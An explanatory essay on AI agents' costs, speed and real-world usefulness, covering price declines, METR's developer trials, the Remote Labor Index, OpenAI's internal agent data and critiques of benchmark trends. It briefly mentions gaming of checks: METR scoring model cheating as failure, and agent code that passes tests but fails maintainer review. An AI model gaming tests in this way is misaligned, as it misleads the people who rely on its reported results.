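If the job costs $60 by hand, the average cost is $48 with the 40% agent and $24 with the 80% agent. The agent is worth trying whenever its chance of success, p, is greater than the cost of running and reviewing it divided by the cost of doing the job by hand. In this example, that threshold is 20%. An agent that fails most of the time can still save money if checking its work is much cheaper than doing it.

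### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given level of ability has fallen very quickly. Gundlach and colleagues measured this by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price on offer at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ log(s / (1 − s)) + β₂t

Here s is the model's score and t is the time in years, so the price of a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. These are the results for models that improved on earlier ones in score or price:

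| Test | Yearly fall in price for the same score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Only the last of these is a test of agents, and its interval includes 1, so the data don't rule out that the price stayed the same. The science and mathematics results are much more certain. The rate of decline also depended on the score. In science, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold per year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

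To find out how much of the fall came from better technology, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at models whose weights anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, these prices fell 4.6-fold per year. Hardware became about 30% cheaper per year, so better models and software account for the remaining factor of 3.2 per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this estimate half the weight in its average of four measures of efficiency, although the estimate is much lower than other measures.

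More recent estimates are higher. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (CatalystNeuro, August 2026) estimates a 30-fold fall over the previous year. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the level of performance.

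The price of a given level of performance can fall much faster than the average. In January 2025, an early model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents per question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports that GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score in mid-2026 for $0.0004 per question, a roughly 725-fold fall in under 18 months. At Roodman's average rate, the price would have fallen less than 50-fold.

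These savings mostly go to people who switch to a newer model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in which a company changed the token price of an existing proprietary model. Developers who keep such a model can still cut costs by changing the scaffold. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Gundlach and colleagues found that this can reduce costs a hundredfold in extreme cases.

The best available results have become more expensive. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold per year, depending on the test. Newer models were often larger and used many more tokens to reason. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the total cost still rises tenfold. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

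### Whether an agent's hourly cost is rising

Agents also attempt longer tasks than they used to. If METR's 50% time horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows about sevenfold in a year. A person would charge about seven times as much for a task seven times as long, so an agent whose cost per task also grew sevenfold would remain as competitive with people on cost as before. If the cost grew faster, the best agents would become less and less competitive.

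In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimated the hourly cost of AI agents from a METR chart, which showed how each model's time horizon grew with the amount of money it could spend on a task. Ord divided the spending limit by the horizon to get the cost per hour of work, counted as the hours a human would need. METR's human engineers cost about $120 per hour.

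Each model had a point at which this hourly cost was lowest. It was $40 for o3 and only 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Beyond that point, extra money bought less and less:

| Model | Cheaper point on the curve | Near the model's full horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 per hour | $13 per hour |
| GPT-5 | $13 per hour (45-minute tasks) | $120 per hour (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 per hour | $350 per hour (1.5-hour tasks) |

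Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend partly reflects spending that can't continue, and agents will become practical for long tasks later than the trend implies. But Ord warns that the chart covers few models. He adds that METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, so those estimates may be several times too high.

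A later reply to Ord used METR's public data to calculate the cost of successful runs. For tasks near each model's 50% horizon, the typical cost was about 3% of what a person would charge, and it had not risen as models improved. The horizon doubled about every three months, both with no spending limit and when the agent could spend only 1/32 of the human cost on each task.

The two analyses differ so much because Ord's method calculates hourly costs from a spending limit rather than actual spending. To reach its full horizon in METR's chart, GPT-5 needed a limit high enough to finish some tasks of four hours or more. Ord's method divides that limit by a horizon of less than two hours, although most tasks of that length cost much less than the limit. According to the reply, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a limit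 of more than $10. The reply estimates that the method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64.

This objection is convincing, and the result with spending limits is good evidence that higher spending did not drive METR's trend. But the 3% figure is too low for a business to use directly, because it leaves out failed runs and review. At 3%, a run on a two-hour task that a person would do for $240 would cost about $7. If half the runs succeeded and each run needed $10 of review, each success would cost about $34, or 14% of the human price. The agent would still be much cheaper, but most of the cost would be review.

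### Why long tasks can still be expensive

Failure can make tasks far beyond an agent's horizon very expensive, even when its hourly cost is low. Suppose the agent has Ord's constant failure rate, so that its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon. If the agent costs c per human hour of work, the task takes a person t hours and the 50% horizon is T, then:

cost per success = c × t × 2^(t/T)

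A person who charges w per hour costs w × t, so the two are equally expensive when:

t = T × log₂(w / c)

An agent with a two-hour horizon that costs $4 per hour is cheaper than a $120-per-hour engineer on tasks of up to 9.8 hours. Cutting the agent's hourly rate tenfold raises this limit to 16.5 hours, while doubling its horizon raises it to 19.6 hours. The rate has less effect because the limit is proportional to the horizon but grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the engineer's rate and the agent's.

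This calculation leaves out the cost of review, and real agents may do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies. It also assumes the task can't be divided. If the agent attempted a 20-hour job without intermediate checks, each success would cost about $82,000. If a person could split the job into ten two-hour parts and check each part for $10 before the next began, the whole job would cost about $360, because a mistake would waste only the work on one part. Many jobs are hard to divide this neatly, but checking work partway through can save far more money than a discount on tokens.

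### How many agents the world's chips can run

If many people find agents worth paying for, the number of chips could limit their use. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that new computing capacity doubles about every nine months. This estimate counts the raw speed of the chips sold each quarter, but newer chips can be better at running models than their raw speed suggests, so Epoch built a separate index of how well chips run models.

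On this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, November 2026). Stewart, in *The Epoch Brief* for October 2026, cites an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their spending on coding agents about every month. If demand keeps outpacing supply, Epoch AI expects a shortage soon, especially for agents with long contexts.

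A shortage would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Those users would not necessarily end up with weaker models than they use now, because small models improve so quickly that they soon match today's best. The price of a given level of ability could therefore keep falling while the strongest agents become more expensive.

### How fast an agent works

An agent's speed depends only partly on how many tokens per second its model writes. Suppose that at each step the model takes 2 seconds to start its answer and 5 seconds to write 500 tokens, and then a test takes 10 seconds. A run of 50 steps would take about 14 minutes. A model that writes twice as fast would cut this only to about 12 minutes, because the tests take most of the time.

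The output rate also depends on how many agents share the hardware. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replays records of real coding agents and counts how many agents a system can run at once while each starts answering and writes fast enough for users to accept. The same hardware could serve more agents if the speed target were lower, so users often have to choose between a fast agent and a cheap one.

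Even with these delays, the agents that METR tests are typically several times faster than people. METR does not publish exact times, since they vary greatly with the company that runs the model and the details of the scaffold. The comparison also covers only successful runs and excludes the time a person spends giving instructions and checking the work.

Explaining a task to an agent and checking the result can take up all the time the agent saves. Suppose a programmer could fix a bug in 40 minutes. Explaining it to the agent takes 10 minutes, the run takes 14 and checking the result takes 20. If the programmer waits during the run, the job takes 44 minutes, even though the agent worked almost three times as fast as the programmer would have.

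If the programmer does something else during the run, their own time drops to 30 minutes. But if the agent fails half the time and the programmer then fixes the bug by hand, the average rises to 50 minutes. The agent saves time only if it succeeds in more than 75% of its runs. Even with many agents running in parallel, one programmer can handle only two tasks per hour if each needs 30 minutes of attention.

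### METR's trial with developers in 2025

METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 to test whether AI tools save time. According to Willison, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects. They chose 246 tasks, most of which they expected to take an hour or two, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They believed that AI had made them 20% faster, according to the blogger Dubach (2026). Even experts' estimates of how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence.

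A plausible reason for the slowdown is that these developers already knew their projects well. Someone who can fix a problem quickly has little time to save, but still has to explain the problem to the model and check the answer. The result may have been different for people working on unfamiliar code.

The trial also provides little evidence about agents that work alone. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant could not remember whether they had used agents at the beginning. They found that models released later in the trial needed much less guidance. They also kept some important or daunting tasks out of the study, in case they were randomly assigned to the group without AI.

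### The follow-up and what changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks, and many developers were by now using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
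| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero change. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so their predictions seem to have been somewhat useful.

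METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the study was most likely to miss the people and tasks that gained most from AI. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 per hour, which probably made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of participants left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

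Some developers also worked on other tasks while an agent was running, which makes the time per task a poor measure of productivity. Suppose a programmer who normally finishes a task in 40 minutes now supervises three agents at once, each on a separate task, and finishes all three tasks in an hour. Each task takes 20 minutes longer from start to finish, but the programmer's output doubles.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially, but in its detailed account it calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. The improvement probably came partly from better models, which need less guidance and correction, and partly from people learning to do other work while an agent runs. The trial can't separate the two causes. It also predates the much stronger agents of late 2026, so its estimates are probably too low for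 them.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, estimates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. Others at METR disagree. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, but agents may write longer code for the same job.

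The rest of a developer's work also limits the gain. If coding takes up a share f of the work and becomes s times faster, and nothing else changes, then the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Dubach puts coding at 25% to 35% of software development. At 35%, even instant coding would make the whole job only about 1.5 times as fast. Kwa's estimate could still be right if coding was a larger part of the work at Anthropic, or if researchers now take on useful projects they would once have skipped because the code took too long to write.

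## Agents in ordinary work

In most of the tests described so far, the agent gets a clear task and a program marks the result. In ordinary work, the instructions often leave things out, and a client or colleague decides whether the result is good enough. There is less evidence about this kind of work, but much more than in early 2025. Success rates are mostly lower than the test scores suggest.

### Freelance projects judged by people

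The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 per project.

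An agent has to complete each project from start to finish. Evaluators then compare the result with a paid professional's work, according to The Decoder. The main score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good. In the table below, the scores from late 2025 come from UNU's *Beyond the Hype*, an article from the United Nations University, and the later ones from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

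| Agent or model | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Late 2025 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late 2025 | 2.1% |
| Manus | Late 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in the Claude Cowork scaffold | Early to mid-2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

The best score rose more than sixfold in about eight months, from roughly 6 projects to 38. (The Decoder gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) The July results used both newer models and stronger scaffolds, so we can't tell how much of the rise an older model could have achieved with a better scaffold. Models released since July, such as Claude Fable 5.2, may well do better.

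These scores are much lower than the results on software tasks would suggest. METR's curve for GPT-5 in August 2025 implies a success rate of about 13% on a 25-hour task, but GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. Part of the reason is surely that many of the projects involve drawings, video or games, while METR's tasks are mostly software.

The automation rate also gives no credit for partial work. An agent that draws a good floor plan but gets one room wrong may fail the project, even though an architect could correct the plan in minutes. An agent with a low rate can still be worth trying. If running the agent and checking its work cost $60 on a $600 project, the agent would pay for itself at any success rate above 10%. At those costs, Fable 5 would have been worth using in July, but GPT-5.5 would not.

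The test may also overstate what agents can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. They expect agents to become more useful as their scores on the Index rise, but say that even a high score would not mean agents could take over a whole profession. A freelance designer, for example, also has to find out what the client wants, and may have to change the client's mind.

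### Code that passes the tests but fails the review

METR found a similar gap in programming. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, would reject about half of the changes that pass SWE-bench's tests, often because of poor code quality or violations of the project's conventions.

The online shop's agent, for example, might fix the discount by copying the whole price calculation and changing one line in the copy. All the tests would pass, but a programmer who later changed the sales tax would have to remember to do it in both places. A maintainer would probably reject the agent's change for that reason.

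If maintainers reject half of the changes that pass the tests, an agent that scores 80% on the tests produces acceptable work only 40% of the time. The rejected changes still have some value. Maintainers reject some of their colleagues' changes too, and they usually explain what to fix, so an agent could often revise its work and try again. A developer can also put a project's conventions in the agent's standing instructions, which would improve the agent in the strict sense but do little about poor judgement in the design of the code.

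### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

The most detailed figures on agents in daily use come from two OpenAI reports on coding agents in the company's own research organisation. *Research acceleration* (2026) came out in September, and a second report with the same main title followed on 18 November. OpenAI counts everyone in that organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

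EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results from November. They show how often agents finished a task without human intervention:

| Estimated time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, which means running finished models for users.

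For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcome of each task, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, along with any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November comparison used an updated version of the method, so figures from the two reports aren't exactly comparable. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably favours tasks with a clear result, as most benchmarks do, although these tasks came from real work.

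Better agents may not explain all of the improvement since March. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose they delegated only the two kinds of work above, and the success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other. If monitoring rose from none of the tasks to 39% of them, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% with the same agent.

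The September report shows that the mix of work changed. OpenAI sorted the tokens its agents used by research activity, using a list from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, most of the use was for writing research and infrastructure code. By August, use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Researchers were also delegating longer tasks, which may have lowered the success rate within each group if those tasks were also vaguer.

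Researchers' behaviour also provides evidence that the agents are useful, and this evidence doesn't depend on an AI's judgement of success. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

In the six months before the September report, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If that was still true in October, when agents finished 35% of tasks alone, then agents finished over 70% with or without help. This is a rough estimate, because the method changed between the reports and agents may have needed less help by October.

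OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that fails at most half-day tasks on its own could still fit that description, because OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction.

### Spending, running time and "AI slop"

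OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. At the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, the median researcher's daily use was worth just over $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October. The October figure was 62% higher than September's. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from about $7,000 in mid-August to $23,000 in October. OpenAI says the recent growth could have several causes, including more activity, more expensive models and changes to the scaffolds.

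For comparison, eight hours of work by METR's human engineers would cost about $960. The company presumably runs the models for less than the list price, but an ordinary business would not get that discount. A business that worked this way would have to be confident that the agents' output was worth more than that of a second or third employee.

OpenAI also measures how long the agents run. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. By the November report, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

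*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the figure counts only how long agents run, so it doesn't show that research at OpenAI now goes three times as fast, or nearly six. It doesn't measure discoveries, successful experiments or improvements to models. A researcher who leaves four agents running for six hours has used three agent workdays, even if all four repeated the same mistake the whole time. The figure could also understate the agents' contribution, since an agent often does in one hour what would take a person several.

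OpenAI's count of experiments comes a little closer to measuring research. Experiments per active experimenter grew along with Codex use and reached a record in August. But the company's computing power also grew, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, so overall progress should speed up less than any of these measures.

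The researchers value the agents but complain about the work they produce. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made output. Both views can be right if the agents save a lot of labour when somebody else chooses the tasks and checks the results. But the survey is weak evidence of how much labour they save, because developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

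The weakness in judgement may be shrinking. The Rundown AI reports that the interviewees credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a task can count even if a person helped. OpenAI's success rates leave out any task that needed help, so the two measures aren't directly comparable. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind Anthropic's figure.

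### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

Naam argues that such company data contradict the best-known forecasts of AI progress. Naam compares the length of real tasks that agents finish at OpenAI and Google with the length that METR's benchmark trend predicts for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the predicted lengths are 33 times the real length at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. The gap is larger for the strongest models available on 1 September. The trend predicts 80% success on tasks of 26.7 hours for these models, which Naam puts at 133 times the real length at OpenAI and 177 times that at Google. This implies that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

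Naam estimated the benchmark side of this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR did not measure it. METR estimated an 80% horizon of about 3 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well. Three hours is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That gap is still very large, though far smaller than 133 times, and it compares one company's model with another company's work.

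The choice of success rate matters even more. If we apply METR's formula to the success rates that OpenAI published, and treat each group of tasks as having a typical length in the middle of its range, we get these rough horizons:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's data | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

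Each column is based on only two success rates, and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks far shorter than either group. Still, they are close to Naam's 12 minutes and fit the claim that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown slowly. The 50% horizon, however, grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. METR's horizons have doubled every 131 days, a little over four months, since 2023. So the same data can show either near-stagnation or growth close to the benchmark trend, depending on the threshold.

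An 80% horizon can be so short partly because some real requests fail whatever their length. The researcher may have left out a necessary fact, or the agent may lack access to a file. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, and the agent's success on the rest falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's does. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent then has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. The impossible requests cut the 80% horizon by a factor of almost 6, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 1.6. METR's self-contained tasks include few such cases.

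Those failures still affect a business, so a measure of usefulness should include them. But many of them result more from how people give instructions than from the limits of the model, and better instructions or wider access might fix them without any change to the model.

The two sets of tasks differ in other ways that widen the gap. METR's human times come from people who were new to the project, whereas an estimate for a task at OpenAI may assume someone who knows the code. A task estimated at two hours at OpenAI could therefore be much longer on METR's scale. OpenAI's main figures also exclude any success that involved human intervention, even if a researcher stepped in early to save time and the agent might have succeeded anyway.

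Users choose which tasks to give an agent, which could bias the results in either direction. Researchers who give an agent only the tasks they expect it to complete will raise its success rate. If they give a better agent vaguer and harder work, its success rate will rise less than its ability. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

Timing errors probably don't explain the whole difference, since even the large systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered would change METR's horizons only by a factor of 2.3. The gap also remains at a 50% success rate, where METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, about five times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October data. The real gap may be larger, since OpenAI's researchers had newer models by then.

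Naam is therefore right that METR's horizons are a poor guide to how long a company can leave an agent to do real work alone. The claim that the gap keeps growing is weaker, because at 50% success OpenAI's data show nearly the same growth rate as the benchmark. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic, so the argument mostly concerns two companies. Naam lists as an objection that Anthropic may be far ahead.

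### Tasks that need judgement

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tried to close part of this gap by adding tasks that no program can mark, so people have to judge the quality of a model's thinking. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

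Models have also improved at the design task. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Even a borderline pass is hard to reconcile with the statement that no design was useful, unless the bar was set below usefulness. The designs have gone from plainly bad to nearly acceptable in about a year, but nobody has a scale for measuring that improvement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

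Training probably explains much of the difference between these tasks and programming, because reinforcement learning depends on a fast way to check results. Finding out whether a new research direction was a good choice may take months, and experts may still disagree afterwards.

Another group, AI as Normal Technology, reached a similar result with longer projects. Its *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that such research remains challenging for the best agents. The group calls its findings tentative and plans to use a larger sample, newer models and possibly better scaffolds. Better scaffolds might fix some of the failures without a change to the model. The group also acknowledges that it is known for its scepticism about rapid self-improvement by AI, which could affect how it designs and interprets a test with no automatic marking. To limit this, it recruited collaborators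 who did not all share its views and published their disagreements.

A large volume of agent output creates work for people even when a program can check much of it. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reports. Most offices have no equivalent of a proof checker, so an employee who receives ten reports from an agent has to read all ten to find the one with an error.
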